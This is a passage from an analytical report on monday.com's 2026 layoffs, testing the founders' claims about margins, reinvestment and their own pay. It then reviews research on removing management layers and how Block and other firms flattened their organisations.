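| $160,000 | $99 million | $41 million | $33 million | $25 million |
| $200,000 | $124 million | $52 million | $41 million | $31 million |

Glazer's $100 million divided by 620 people is about $161,000 each, so the middle row is probably the closest. In that row, the estimated 2026 saving is between $25 million and $41 million, while forecast profit rose by $29 million. Even in the most generous case, with expensive employees who all leave the payroll by 1 August, more than half of the saving would go to profit. If the company had planned to reinvest 80% of a $41 million saving, the forecast should have risen by only about half a percentage point.

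The forecast could have risen for other reasons. In the second quarter, which had ended three weeks earlier, the company earned an adjusted operating profit of $61.1 million, a margin of 17%. At a margin of 13% it would have earned about $47 million. If management had expected a result closer to that, the difference could account for nearly half of the $29 million. The company had also stopped expanding its workforce in May, which saves money without any dismissals.

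However, Glazer linked the higher margin to the cuts. On the August call, Derrick Wood of TD Cowen noted that the company was raising its margin by a couple of percentage points while promising to reinvest, and asked where the money would go. Glazer replied that the company had already raised the 2026 forecast because "we have partial year benefit of the restructuring", and that he expected the margin to grow again in 2027. By then the 2026 margin forecast had risen again, to about 16%, or $230 million to $234 million. That is roughly $40 million more than a 13% margin would have produced, about as much as the dismissals could save in five months.

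Zinman's statement can still be true if he meant "purpose" strictly, because a company may reorganise for speed and accept a higher margin as a side effect. But management already expected the higher margin when it wrote the letter, since it published the higher forecast on the same day.

### How much the company has reinvested

Glazer had forecast an adjusted operating profit of $57 million to $59 million for the third quarter (July to September), the first to include the cuts. The company earned $89.35 million, a margin of 23.7%, according to FinancialContent's *MNDY Q3 2026 deep dive* (2026).

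| | April to June 2026 | July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $364.6 million | $377.5 million |
| Adjusted operating costs (revenue minus adjusted profit) | $303.5 million | $288.2 million |
| Adjusted operating profit | $61.1 million | $89.4 million |
| Adjusted operating margin | 17% | 23.7% |

Costs fell by about $15 million from one quarter to the next. The company would have saved about $19 million by the end of September if every dismissed employee had left the payroll on 22 July, or about $11 million if they had been given a month's notice. The fall in costs is therefore about what the dismissals would produce with very little reinvestment, although other costs, such as marketing, can also move by several million dollars in a quarter.

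The gap between the forecast and the result is more surprising. Glazer already knew about the dismissals when he made the forecast on 10 August, so the dismissals can't explain why profit came in about $31 million higher. Revenue was $8.5 million above the middle of his range, which leaves well over $20 million that the company had expected to spend and didn't. Slow reinvestment is an obvious possible reason, since recruiting engineers takes months. Employees may also have resigned without being replaced.

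The promise had no deadline, so the spending may come later than the savings, and there are signs that the company is acting on the promise. FinancialContent reports that the company has launched monday Frontier, a group of forward deployed engineers and other staff who help customers adopt AI. *monday.com Targets $380 Million to $382 Million in Fiscal 2026’s Final Quarter* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company said its fourth-quarter outlook reflected investment in enterprise sales, product development and AI.

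Neither Zinman nor Glazer has said what counts as reinvestment, either. In his answer to Wood, Glazer listed talent, products and AI, and added that AI brings a lot of cost, which would reduce the savings. Because monday.com sells AI agents, it has to pay for the computing they use. If it counts that spending as reinvestment, it could keep its promise without hiring anybody.

### The case for a cost cut

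The fall in monday.com's share price had given the founders good reason to cut costs. UC Today reported in late July that the shares had fallen by more than half in 2026 and by roughly 75% from their highest point in the previous year. Other reports from early August put the fall since January at about 40%. By either figure, the company was worth far less than when it listed in 2021.

Much of the fall reflected a fear that AI tools would let customers make such software themselves. UC Today reports that in February two CNBC reporters who had never worked as programmers used Claude Code to build a working tool with boards, task assignments and status tracking in a morning. A copy like that would need much more work before a bank could use it, because somebody has to secure it, maintain it and connect it to other systems. But it can make customers less willing to pay a high price per user,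 and a company that may have to charge less has good reason to cut costs.

The company had also hired very fast. In November 2025 it had 3,018 employees, 151 more than a quarter earlier, and expected its workforce to grow by about 30% that year, according to Alpha Spread's *Monday.Com Ltd*. If it met that forecast, it began 2025 with roughly 2,400 people. It expects to end 2026 with about 2,500. The July cut therefore undoes most of one year's hiring, and overhiring would explain the size of the cut at least as well as a new product does.

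A stronger shekel also raises the company's costs, because most of its developers work in Israel and it reports its results in dollars. To use invented exchange rates, a programmer who earns 40,000 shekels a month costs about $11,100 when a dollar buys 3.6 shekels and $13,300 when it buys only 3, a fifth more for the same salary. Glazer said that currency movements, mainly the stronger shekel, took about 2.1 percentage points off the second-quarter margin, which is nearly $8 million. He assumed a loss of one to two points for the whole year. The higher forecast of 22 July would roughly offset a two-point loss.

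Unlike Wix, monday.com didn't give the shekel as a reason for its layoffs, although 56% of the jobs it cut were in Israel. That share may just reflect where its employees work.

### The company's reply

The founders can point out that companies usually cut costs when business is bad, and theirs was growing. Revenue rose 22% in the second quarter. Spending on research and development was 23% of revenue, up from 20% a year earlier, although Mann said the exchange rate accounted for some of the increase. The company was also still recruiting for the roles it considered most important.

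Monday.com was not short of money either. It held $1.07 billion in cash and marketable securities at the end of June. CTech reports that it had bought back about $735 million of its own shares in the first half of 2026. That is more than seven times the annual savings that Glazer expects from the layoffs.

Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, supported the company's explanation, and UC Today quotes him calling the cuts "a deliberate reset" rather than a sign of distress. He argued that monday.com's boards, permissions and structured workflows give AI agents a more reliable basis for their work than documents or chat histories do. If he is right, the company has something that a copy built in a morning lacks, and spending more on agents makes sense.

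This is a good answer to the suggestion that monday.com had to cut costs to survive, but a weaker one to the suggestion that it did so to please investors. The company spent $735 million on its own shares in six months, which shows that it cares a great deal about their price. By the end of June, the buybacks had used up the whole $870 million the board had authorised, so when the founders announced the layoffs three weeks later, the company had no authorised buybacks left to support the shares.

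The fear of copied software is as much a reason to cut costs as it is to build a product that is harder to copy, which the founders say they are doing, so it doesn't show which motive led to the restructuring. The company could have had both motives, and would probably have made much the same announcement if it did. The founders' denial is hard to accept because it is so absolute. If they had written that they wanted a faster company and also welcomed a cheaper one, little in the accounts would contradict them.

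### AI-washing

Chief executives have an incentive to blame AI for cuts made for other reasons. Saying that AI has changed everything makes them sound ahead of their competitors and spares them from admitting that they hired too many people.

Monday.com denies that AI replaced anyone, so the usual accusation doesn't fit it well. The company also had a commercial reason for the denial. It charges customers for each person who uses its software, and its investors already worry that AI will leave those customers with fewer employees. Telling investors that AI had made a fifth of the company's own staff unnecessary would have added to that worry.

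That raises the opposite suspicion, that the company is playing down its internal use of AI. When Ryan MacWilliams of Wells Fargo asked about the assumptions behind the annual forecast, Glazer mentioned efficiency, "taking advantage of some AI capabilities internally", and, in the same answer, the fall in headcount. He didn't say that one had caused the other. But his forecast assumes that AI will make the company more efficient, whereas Zinman's post gave the impression that AI was almost solely a source of growth.

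The founders' explanation is incomplete, but "AI-washing" is too strong a term for it because that implies AI was a pretext. They attribute the whole cut to a new strategy built on AI, and that strategy is real, since the company rebuilt its product and customers are paying for the result. But the strategy doesn't explain why the company had to cut 20% of its employees rather than 5% or 10%, and the founders have never said how they arrived at the number. The hiring of 2025, the exchange rate and the share price all help explain it, but the founders leave them out.

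### The founders' pay

The founders' denial became harder to believe two weeks later, when the press reported that they were seeking a large pay rise. According to The Jerusalem Post's *After firing 600 workers monday.com CEOs seek double pay*, which reprinted a Globes report, the pay plan would raise each man's total pay from $7.3 million in 2025 to $10.4 million in 2027, $13.9 million in 2028 and $14.6 million in 2029 if he met his targets.

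Most of the increase is in shares. The maximum yearly share award for each founder would be $9.5 million in 2027 and $13.65 million in 2029. Monthly salaries would rise by 19% to 110,000 shekels in 2027 and to 120,000 by 2029. Performance would determine 60% of the share award, down from 70%, while the ceiling on the performance-based part would rise from 100% to 200%.

The company defended the plan mainly by comparing it with pay at similar firms. It said that even after the rise, base salaries would be only about 85% of the group's 25th percentile. It also said that under the existing formula the founders had earned an average of 113.5% of their performance pay between 2023 and 2025, but the cap had limited them to 100%. שולמן (2026), in the Hebrew Ynet article *אחרי פיטורי 620 עובדים*, reports a further argument that revenue had grown from $308 million to $1.2 billion since the company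 listed, while the founders' pay had not changed.

Shulman found these reasons plausible on their face but thought the timing was bad. She compared executive pay to supermarket prices, which always go up for some good reason and never come down. She did not doubt the company's achievements since 2021, but she thought it far from clear that the founders could repeat them, and she saw the layoffs as a sign of how serious the threat from AI had become.

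Globes reports that the company filed the proposal to give the founders more money with the US Securities and Exchange Commission shortly before it laid off 620 people. The company was probably preparing both plans at the same time, which hardly looks better than making the request after the layoffs, and it could have postponed the vote.

Shareholders approved the plan on 6 August, according to CTech. *Monday's AI business surges, but investors send shares down* (CTech, 2026) called the vote contentious. By 2029 the two founders together could receive about $14.6 million a year more than in 2025, or about 15% of the yearly saving from the layoffs. Hardly any of this increase would reduce the adjusted operating margin, which excludes share-based pay.

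The conditions matter more than the amount for judging Zinman's statement about margins. The Jerusalem Post reports that the founders can collect the maximum only if the company achieves exceptional results and "strong profitability" and meets its strategic and financial goals. They therefore stand to gain personally from higher profit, but that doesn't prove they cut jobs for that reason. Nearly every chief executive of a listed company has a similar incentive, and the founders already owned large stakes in the company.

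### Results through November

Third-quarter revenue was $377.5 million, 19.2% more than a year earlier and above the company's forecast of $368 million to $370 million, which was cautious to allow for disruption from the layoffs. Operating profit, including items that the adjusted figures leave out, was 8.3% of revenue, after a small loss in the second quarter.

Revenue growth is slowing, however. It was 22% in the second quarter, and for the fourth the company forecast revenue of $380 million to $382 million, about 14% more than a year before and barely 1% more than in the third quarter. Analysts had expected $385.7 million, according to FinancialContent's *monday.com’s (NASDAQ:MNDY) Q3 2026 sales top estimates but stock drops* (2026). Monday.com tends to forecast low, so actual revenue may well be higher.

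AI products are growing quickly from a very small base. They brought in 17% of net new ARR in the second quarter, and their ARR had reached $36 million by the third. That is a little over 2% of the company's total ARR, which passed $1.5 billion in July. FinancialContent reports that more than 30% of customers who spend over $50,000 a year now pay for AI credits. The number of customers spending that much rose by 204 in the quarter to 5,038, a much smaller gain than in the previous quarter.

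One of the two FinancialContent articles puts net revenue retention at 108%, and the other puts it at 112%. A rate of 108% means that a group of customers who paid $100 a year ago now pays $108, after subtracting those who left. The 108% figure is more likely to describe all customers, because Glazer reported 109% for the second quarter and said in August that he expected 108% for the year.

In November, management gave more detail about the near-term operational difficulties the founders had warned of. The workforce reduction had disrupted sales productivity and customer support, and some of the effects were continuing into the fourth quarter. More small customers were leaving and fewer were joining, partly because the company had chosen to give them less attention. Glazer said the company was "probably a few quarters" away from more stability, and Zinman said the change would not happen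 in a quarter.

Free cash flow, the cash left over after running costs and investment, fell from 14.4% of revenue to 4.2%. Severance payments would have contributed to the fall, since the company pays them in cash but leaves them out of its adjusted profit. The third quarter was therefore much less profitable than the 23.7% margin suggests.

### Profit, share price and the speed of decisions

None of these results measures whether the company now makes decisions faster. Dismissing 620 people would save about $25 million a quarter and raise its margin even if every proposal still took as many months and meetings as before. If decisions became slower, profit would still rise at first, because customers on yearly contracts can't leave straight away.

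Revenue is also weak evidence of whether the restructuring worked, because much of what the company earned between July and September came from subscriptions that customers had bought before the layoffs. A feature that a small team finished in August would need time to attract buyers and might not visibly affect revenue until well into 2027. The disruption in sales and support, which management has acknowledged, also appears sooner than any benefit from better teamwork, so a poor quarter or two would not show that the flatter organisation had failed.

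The share price is even less informative. The 80% rise that an October headline in Globes credited to layoffs and AI agents is measured from the shares' low in April, three months before the layoffs. According to the same article, software companies had fallen together earlier in the year and then partly recovered together. Some of the gain may reflect approval of the cuts, but the rise since April can't distinguish that from the recovery of the whole sector.

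The shares did not rise steadily after July either. On 10 August the company beat expectations for the quarter but left its annual revenue forecast unchanged, and the shares fell by as much as 12% in early trading before recovering some of the loss. By 25 October the company was worth $4.5 billion. The first FinancialContent article, published before trading opened on 9 November, put its value at $3.72 billion. The second, published after trading closed, put it at $3.38 billion, a drop of about 9% around the third-quarter results. Investors sold because of slower growth, even though the company had just reported profit more than 50% above what analysts expected.

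A direct test of the company's explanation would measure how long a proposal takes to become a finished feature, or how many approvals a project needs. Mann gave a similar figure in May for the time it takes to bring products to market. Comparing that time for projects that began before and after 22 July would give much better evidence about the effect of removing management layers than another quarter of higher profit.

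## What removing a management layer does

Arithmetic and research on other companies suggest that losing one management layer is a fairly modest change for a firm of monday.com's size, about 2,500 people, and that the effect depends mostly on who takes over the departing managers' work.

### Spans, managers and levels

In a firm of *N* people, everyone except the chief executive has one boss. If every manager has *s* direct reports, the firm has (*N* − 1) / *s* managers, including the chief executive. If the number of direct reports varies between managers, the formula still holds with *s* as the average, known as the average span. Orgvue's *Span of control*, a guide from a company that sells organisation-planning software, describes a sample firm with 1,505 people and 229 managers, which gives an average span of 1,504 / 229, or about 6.6.

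Monday.com's announcement implied a fall from about 3,100 employees to 2,480. The company later gave slightly higher headcounts, but they lead to the same number of levels. The spans in the table are assumptions, and the two founders count as one chief executive.

| Employees | Assumed span | Managers | Levels below the chief executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,100 | 6 | 517 | 5 |
| 2,480 | 6 | 413 | 5 |
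| 2,480 | 8 | 310 | 4 |

A firm of 2,480 people needs four management layers below the chief executive at a span of six, and three at a span of eight. At a span of six, the first four levels below the chief executive hold 6, 36, 216 and 1,296 people. With the chief executive that makes 1,555, so the other 925 employees go on a fifth level. At a span of eight, the chief executive and the first three levels make 585 people, and the remaining 1,895 fit on the fourth level, which has room for 4,096. In both cases the people on the lowest level manage nobody, so that level is not counted as a management layer.

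If each manager has six direct reports, the job cut alone doesn't remove a level. It shrinks the fifth level from 1,545 people to 925 and eliminates about 100 management posts, because a smaller staff needs fewer managers. Raising the number of direct reports to eight eliminates roughly another 100 management posts and removes one level.

The number of levels is always a whole number, so a small change in the assumptions can add or remove one. At a uniform span of seven, a firm with four levels below the chief executive has room for 2,801 people, so the fall from 3,100 to 2,480 would remove a level without any change in spans. The firm could then widen its spans to about 13, and cut its managers to fewer than 190, before it lost another level. Knowing that a company has removed one layer is therefore little help in estimating how many managers it has removed.

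Removing a layer may also save little time. If each manager at the 2,480-person firm has six direct reports, a request from the bottom passes through four managers before it reaches the chief executive. With eight direct reports each, it passes through three. If each manager takes two working days to pass the request on, the delay falls from eight days to six. That would hardly shorten the delays of "many months" that monday.com's management complained about, unless managers held requests for weeks.

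### Who takes over the managers' work

A company that removes a manager's post still has to get the manager's work done. It can give some of that work to the team, some to the manager above and some to software, but no one will be responsible for any tasks it forgets to reassign.

| Task | Where it can go | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Passing on information | Software, or direct contact between teams | A dashboard shows that a project is late but not why |
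| Settling priorities | The team for its own work, the manager above when teams disagree | Teams duplicate work or spend weeks bargaining |
| Approving | The team within agreed limits, otherwise the manager above | Requests pile up with one busy person |
| Coaching | Experienced colleagues, the manager above, or nobody | Junior staff go on making the same mistakes |
| Judging performance | The manager above, with colleagues' opinions | Someone who rarely sees the work decides on pay |

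Google tried an extreme version of this in its early days, when Larry Page and Sergey Brin got rid of their engineering managers and had a few hundred people report to a single vice-president. *Why it's dangerous to have a company without hierarchy*, an extract in Fast Company Middle East from a book by Martin Gonzalez and Joshua Yellin, says that engineers took expense reports and minor quarrels to the founders. Some projects lacked resources while others duplicated each other, and engineers missed having someone to advise them on their careers. Approvals had moved up to the busiest people in the company, and nobody was doing much coaching or setting of priorities. The founders abandoned the arrangement after a few months.

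In 2014 the online retailer Zappos adopted holacracy, a system in which employees form groups around tasks and each group has full authority over its own decisions. According to Fast Company Middle East, the groups then spent a lot of time negotiating with one another over matters a manager could have settled quickly, and within three years Zappos was restoring some of its hierarchy. Gonzalez and Yellin are arguing for hierarchy and choose cases that support it. Both companies also reduced management much further than monday.com, which has kept many managers.

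When a management layer is removed, other employees may also take on the managers' role unofficially. Stephenson (2023), in *Mark Zuckerberg wants to flatten Meta’s management structure*, writes that companies which tried flatter structures ran into conflicts, confusion about roles and unofficial hierarchies. She teaches management at Clarkson University, and doubts that cutting middle managers does much for efficiency by itself. An unofficial boss may be good at the job, but staff have no clear way to appeal against decisions by someone who officially has no power over them.

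Software is best at passing on information, as monday.com's boards already do. Block, an American payments company, plans to replace much of its managers' coordination with software. An AI agent can also draft a performance review, but someone still has to decide whether the draft is fair and explain it to the employee. That takes longer if the two have had little contact.

In the example above, widening spans from six to eight removes about 100 managers with six direct reports each, so around 600 people, a quarter of the firm, would need a new boss. Success, a business magazine, cites research by the consulting firm Korn Ferry in which 37% of employees who had lost managers felt directionless. That figure is second-hand, and some of those employees may have felt directionless before losing their managers. Still, a firm that moves 600 people at once should expect some confusion.

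### Garicano's model: knowing and asking

*The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2014) gives a simpler version of a theory of what managers are for, which the economist Luis Garicano proposed in 2000. In this theory, training every employee to solve every problem would cost too much, so staff learn to solve the common problems and take the rare ones to a manager who knows more. The manager answers questions and produces nothing directly. A firm can save on training by letting staff ask for help more often, or save on managers by training staff to solve more problems themselves.

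Suppose a programmer meets ten problems a week, solves eight and takes two to her team leader, who spends two hours on each. If the team leader has 24 hours a week for questions, he can look after six programmers. In the model,

span = 1 / (*h* × (1 − *F*)),

where *F* is the share of problems that staff solve themselves and *h* is the share of a manager's available time that one employee would take up by asking about everything. Here *F* is 0.8 and *h* is 20/24, which gives a span of six.

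Now the firm gives its programmers an AI assistant, which can answer a quarter of the questions they used to take to the team leader. Each programmer asks the leader 1.5 questions a week, *F* rises to 0.85, and the leader can look after eight people. Easier access to knowledge has widened the leader's span and moved decisions down to the programmers.

The model predicts that faster communication, by contrast, will centralise decisions, while spans may widen or narrow. If a chat tool halves the time each question takes, the team leader could look after 12 programmers who each still ask two questions a week. But when questions take less time, the firm has less reason to train its programmers, and they have less reason to work things out alone. If they each start asking four questions a week, the span returns to six and the team leader decides twice as much as before.

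The model gives some support to the idea that AI lets a company manage with fewer layers, but only under certain conditions. It holds the number of problems per employee fixed, whereas Mann says AI has raised output per developer by 32%. If developers also meet 32% more problems and still need help with a fifth of them, each takes up 5.3 hours of the team leader's week, and the span falls from six to about 4.5. Monday.com's developers would have to need help with a smaller share of their problems, as well as be more productive, before their managers could take on larger teams.

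The effect also depends on who becomes better informed. In a version of the model with production staff, middle managers and head office, making it easier for the staff to acquire knowledge lets each middle manager look after more people. If AI mainly helps the middle managers, they become more useful to ask, so their staff ask more and each manager can look after fewer people. Head office can then look after more middle managers, because those managers need less help. A company that wants fewer team leaders should therefore give good AI tools to programmers and salespeople before giving their bosses dashboards.

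Automation doesn't necessarily reduce the need for managers either. Bloom and colleagues consider a machine that takes over only the most routine tasks. Staff do less, but managers get the same questions as before, so the number of people each manager supervises doesn't change. An AI agent that closes simple support tickets would be an example if every difficult ticket still went to the manager.

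### The evidence from factories

Bloom and colleagues tested these predictions on manufacturing firms in the United States and seven European countries. They surveyed plants about who made decisions such as hiring, investing in equipment and launching products, and who set the pace of work on the factory floor. They then compared the answers with commercial data on the software each firm used.

The researchers treated two kinds of software as ways of making knowledge easier to get. Enterprise resource planning (ERP) puts a company's orders, inventory and accounts in one database. If a supplier's factory burns down, a plant manager with ERP can see which orders are at risk and reschedule production without waiting for head office. Computer-aided design and manufacturing software lets factory staff design parts and program machines, work that used to involve engineers from elsewhere in the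 company. The researchers treated internal computer networks as a way of making communication easier.

The results broadly matched the theory. Firms with ERP gave plant managers more autonomy, and those with computer-aided design and manufacturing gave more to production workers. These technologies were also associated with wider spans of control. Networks were associated with less autonomy for both groups and had no clear effect on spans.

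Firms that already trust their staff might buy different software, so Bloom and colleagues also looked for differences in technology that had little to do with management style. They used a firm's distance from the birthplace of SAP, the first major ERP supplier, and differences in telecommunications prices between countries. Their results became stronger, which makes it more likely that the technology caused at least part of the change.

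This evidence comes from factories, and from software that long predates generative AI. A company like monday.com is also harder to classify, because its product makes it easier both to acquire knowledge and to communicate. A shared board lets a programmer look up another team's plans without asking anyone, and lets Zinman look up that programmer's overdue task. In a firm of 2,500 people that runs on such boards, the founders could use them either to give teams more authority or to involve themselves in far more of the detail.

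### Whether decisions move down or up

Rajan and Wulf (2003), in *The Flattening Firm*, documented an earlier wave of flattening in more than 300 large American companies. Their data, from surveys by the consulting firm Hewitt Associates, run from 1986 to 1999. Over that time, the number of managers reporting directly to the chief executive rose significantly, and the number of levels between the chief executive and the heads of divisions fell. (A division head here is the lowest manager responsible for a unit's profit.)

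Rajan and Wulf took this as a sign that chief executives were delegating. Companies were appointing more division heads as officers of the firm, and those who moved closer to the top received higher pay and larger long-term incentives. Companies would have little reason to raise pay if only the reporting lines had changed. Knowledge at Wharton reports that senior managers in flatter firms earned more than their counterparts in more hierarchical ones, but junior managers earned less.

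However, Wulf later found in *The Flattened Firm* (2012) that flattening can move control towards the top. Chief executives who removed layers also began to supervise more heads of functions, such as finance and personnel, directly. In interviews, they said they had flattened their companies to get closer to the business, which suggests that many wanted to be more involved in running it.

Both studies concern the top of very large companies and offer little evidence about team leaders. At monday.com they are most relevant to the separate groups for CRM and service. If the heads of those groups report to Mann and Zinman and can set prices, hire staff and change priorities themselves, the company has delegated some authority. If they have to take each of those decisions to the founders, removing a layer could make decisions wait longer. The pay findings also suggest that some of the saving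 from removing managers will go toward higher pay for those who remain, since their jobs have grown.

### Layers and company performance

Lee's *The myth of the flat start-up* (2022) examines creative and commercial success separately in a large sample of game development start-ups. Fast Company Middle East reports that the studios had made more than 190,000 games, and that each additional management layer was associated with customer ratings about 1% lower and global sales 14% higher.

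So a game that would have scored 80 out of 100 and sold 100,000 copies would, with one more layer, score about 79 and sell 114,000. Lee attributes this to flat studios being better at coming up with ideas but worse at finishing them. Without enough managers, employees explore ideas aimlessly and compete for projects, and the few managers can't direct everyone. He told Knowledge at Wharton that successful start-ups that begin flat usually add managers when they reach about 20 or 30 employees.

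Lee's results don't show that monday.com will lose 14% of its sales for each layer it removes. A studio that hires its first managers gets somebody to stop bad projects, whereas a firm that goes from four layers to three still has hundreds of people who can do that. Well-run studios may also be more likely both to appoint managers and to sell games. Lee's explanation is more useful here than his numbers. Small teams that choose their own work may come up with better features for monday service, but somebody still has to make them drop the features that customers won't buy.

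Ewens and Giroud (2025), in *Corporate Hierarchy*, studied companies closer to monday.com's size, as well as larger ones. They used the online CVs of about seven million employees at 3,128 listed American firms between 2016 and 2023, and inferred each firm's layers from how people moved between jobs. If employees often move from one job to another but rarely back, the second job probably ranks higher. Jobs with similar ranks form a layer.

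The median firm had eight layers by this measure, even though the median workforce was only about 700. That is far more than the three or four management layers in the arithmetic above, because Ewens and Giroud count ranks on a career ladder. In their data, a junior and a senior programmer could be on different layers but report to the same team leader. A company can remove a reporting level without changing its career ladder, so their results are only a rough guide to flattening.

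Ewens and Giroud compared firms of similar size in the same industry and found that those with more layers were more profitable but had higher overheads and less revenue per employee. Judging by their estimates, a firm with seven layers instead of eight would have about $23,000 more revenue per employee and a return on assets about 0.3 percentage points lower. They warn that these are correlations. Still, the figures are a reason not to judge monday.com's restructuring by revenue per employee, which will almost certainly rise after a 20% cut whether or not the company has improved.

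Their study also casts some doubt on the founders' argument that a new and difficult market calls for fewer layers. In Garicano's model, firms facing higher demand or more complicated problems add layers because staff need more help. Ewens and Giroud found this pattern at pharmaceutical companies, which increased their layers by about 3% to 4% relative to other firms after the Covid-19 pandemic began. Monday.com has also taken on unfamiliar problems while its revenue grows, but it has removed layers. It may have had too many to begin with, or its problems may require speed more than expertise.

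### AI and the work of managers

Ewens and Giroud also measured a firm's adoption of AI by the share of its job advertisements in which it asked for AI skills, and found that firms reduced their layers as that share grew. Their main estimate implies that a firm whose share rose from zero to 10% would have about 6% fewer layers, or about half a layer fewer if it started with eight.

The result is suggestive but weak. All four measures of AI adoption gave results in the same direction, but each was statistically significant only at the 10% level, a lenient standard. Few firms added or removed management layers during the period, which makes any effect hard to detect. The data also end in 2023, before companies had AI agents that could do much of a programmer's or salesperson's job. Today's tools could have a much larger effect, but the study can't show that. It also gives no reason to expect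 a firm of 2,500 people to need one fewer layer just because it hires AI specialists.

Manuel Hoffmann, who led a 2024 working paper on how programmers use generative AI, expects the technology to flatten hierarchies and reduce the need for many middle-management tasks. The American Association for Physician Leadership quotes his forecast. The forecast fits the theory, since a programmer who can get an answer from an AI model has less need to ask a manager, but his research covered only coding.

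So far, software managers seem to have more to do. In a survey reported by O'Reilly, a technology publisher, 29% of software managers had more direct reports and 22% had more teams. Respondents most often mentioned spending more time on technical strategy and system design decisions. AI may be taking over some of their routine work, but employers have filled the time with larger teams and harder decisions. For monday.com, that would mean keeping managers who understand the product well, since more of the difficult questions will reach them.

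Managers also affect whether staff use AI. Gallup's *How Managers Impact Team Productivity* reports that in American organisations that had adopted AI, leadership by managers was one of the two strongest drivers of frequent use. Employees who strongly agreed that their manager supported the team's use of AI were 8.7 times as likely to strongly agree that AI had transformed work in their organisation. Some of that difference will be due to employees who are enthusiastic about their employer answering both questions more favourably. But a company that wants all its staff to work with AI agents should be careful about removing the managers who are showing them how.

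Removing a management layer also puts expertise at risk in the longer term. *Skill Deprioritization*, a study accepted by *Management Science*, found that firms quickly and selectively reduced their demand for certain skills after generative AI appeared, and did so more strongly after OpenAI released GPT-4. It raises the possibility that human expertise will gradually disappear from the areas that AI automates. In Garicano's terms, the manager is the person who can solve problems nobody else can. A firm that stops training such people may not notice the loss until its AI model gives a wrong answer and nobody at the firm can correct it.

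### How many people one manager can look after

The average number of direct reports per manager has been rising in the United States. *Span of Control*, Harter's January 2026 report for the polling company Gallup, puts it at 12.1 in 2025, up from 10.9 a year earlier. Harter puts the increase since 2013 at nearly 50%, which implies an average of a little over eight that year. Fortune (2026) wrote that the number had "nearly doubled" over the same period, which overstates Gallup's figure.

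The average is also misleading because a few very large teams pull it up. The median American manager has five or six direct reports, while 13% have 25 or more. By the arithmetic above, a firm of 2,480 people would need every manager to have about seven or eight direct reports to remove a layer, which is slightly more than the American median and far below the average.

Harter gives some reason to think managers can cope with a change of that size. Across seven studies with 44,025 responses, about seven in ten employees who strongly agreed that they had received meaningful feedback in the past week were engaged in their work, whatever the size of their team. Among other employees, one in four were engaged. Employees who already like their jobs may be more likely to call feedback meaningful, so the weekly feedback itself probably explains only part of the gap. Harter recommends a conversation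 of 15 to 30 minutes with each person every week, which takes an hour and a half to three hours for six people and two to four hours for eight.

Managers' other duties are a more serious constraint. Nearly all the managers in Gallup's American study also did work of their own, such as programming or serving customers, and the median manager spent 40% of their time on it. Those who spent more than that were less engaged, and their engagement fell further as their teams grew. A team leader at monday.com who writes code for half the week may manage five people well but eight badly. Gallup sells tools for choosing and training managers, so it has a commercial interest in finding that good managers matter, but the point about time doesn't depend on that finding.

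Quantum Workplace, which sells employee surveys, found a similar pattern in how staff rate their managers. Ratings dipped by about two points for managers with nine to 16 direct reports and declined noticeably beyond that. They also fell when a team was unusually large for the company, even if it wasn't large in absolute terms. The effect at monday.com therefore depends on how evenly it has spread the extra people. Giving most managers one or two more should do little harm, but doubling a few teams and leaving most unchanged would strain a small number of managers, and that strain wouldn't show up in a company-wide average.

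## How other companies flattened in 2026

Amazon, Block, Meta, Wix and the American cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase all announced job cuts and fewer managers in the months before monday.com did. Coinbase cut 14% of its staff and replaced managers with "player-coaches", according to a May headline in Fortune. The companies explained AI's role in these changes very differently.

| Company and month (2026) | Jobs cut | Layers or spans | Role the company gave AI | Planned substitute for managers |
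|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, January | About 16,000, or 5% of corporate staff | "Reducing layers", no number | None in the announcement | Teams with more "ownership" |
| Block, February | Over 4,000, or about 40% | About five layers, with two or three as the goal | Lets fewer people do the work, and will coordinate them | An AI model of the company, project owners and player-coaches |
| Meta, May | About 8,000, or 10% | Up to 50 people per manager in some teams | Raises productivity | Small "pods", with AI helping to set priorities |
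| Wix, May | About 1,000, or 20% | "Fewer levels", no number | Changes how companies work | "Clearer ownership", no detail |
| Monday.com, July | About 620, or 20% | "Fewer" layers, no number | Changes the product but does not replace staff | Small autonomous teams |

### How Block decided on 40%

Block owns the payment services Square and Cash App. On 26 February, its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, announced that the company would cut its workforce from over 10,000 employees to just under 6,000. Block's *Q4 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2026) calls this "nearly half", though the figures give a cut of a little over 40%.

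Dorsey said openly that AI lets fewer people do the work, a claim monday.com's founders deny. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes his claim that a much smaller team using Block's AI tools "can do more and do it better." Fortune (2026) reported that he also conceded Block's layoffs were partly a reaction to overhiring during the pandemic.

In Sequoia's podcast interview *Jack Dorsey*, Dorsey later explained how Block decided how many people to keep. He said that AI coding models improved noticeably in December 2025. His senior colleagues tried them over the holidays and came back agreeing that they would not build a company of that size or structure if they were starting again. They then worked out separately the fewest people Block needed to keep its services running, to satisfy its regulators, and to deliver the growth it had promised investors while rebuilding around AI, and they added a margin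 for mistakes. The process took less than three weeks from first discussion to layoffs, and Dorsey admits they still made mistakes.

Three weeks is very little time to decide which 4,000 people to cut. Dorsey has at least described his method, which monday.com's founders have never done for their 20% cut. But his three questions were all about headcount, and a company could answer them without knowing how many management layers it had. They therefore explain the size of the cut much better than they explain the flattening.

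### Dorsey and Botha's argument

Dorsey explained the flattening nearly five weeks later in an essay he wrote with Roelof Botha, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia. Botha sits on Block's board, which had approved the layoffs, so neither man is neutral.

Dorsey and Botha's *From Hierarchy to Intelligence* argues that hierarchy exists to move information. One person can manage only about three to eight others well, so an organisation of thousands needs layers of managers to gather news from below and pass decisions down. Each layer adds delay, which companies have accepted because they had no other way to coordinate so many people. The paper concludes that companies no longer need permanent middle management, because AI can now keep an up-to-date picture of a whole company and share it with anyone who asks.

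Their first example is the Roman army, in which eight soldiers shared a tent under a junior leader, ten tents made a century, six centuries made a cohort and ten cohorts made a legion. They present this as proof of the three-to-eight limit, but two of the four spans are ten. The Romans seem to have been more flexible than the theory allows. American employers also exceed the limit today. Gallup found that 13% of managers have 25 or more direct reports.

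### What Block wants to build

The proposal starts with a "company world model", an AI system that continuously reads the records employees leave as they work. Block's staff work remotely, so most of what they do produces messages, documents, code or recorded meetings. The system uses these records to work out what each team is building, what is holding it up and where the company is putting its effort. A programmer who wants to know whether another team has finished a change can ask the system. Previously, she might have asked her manager to check with the other team's manager.

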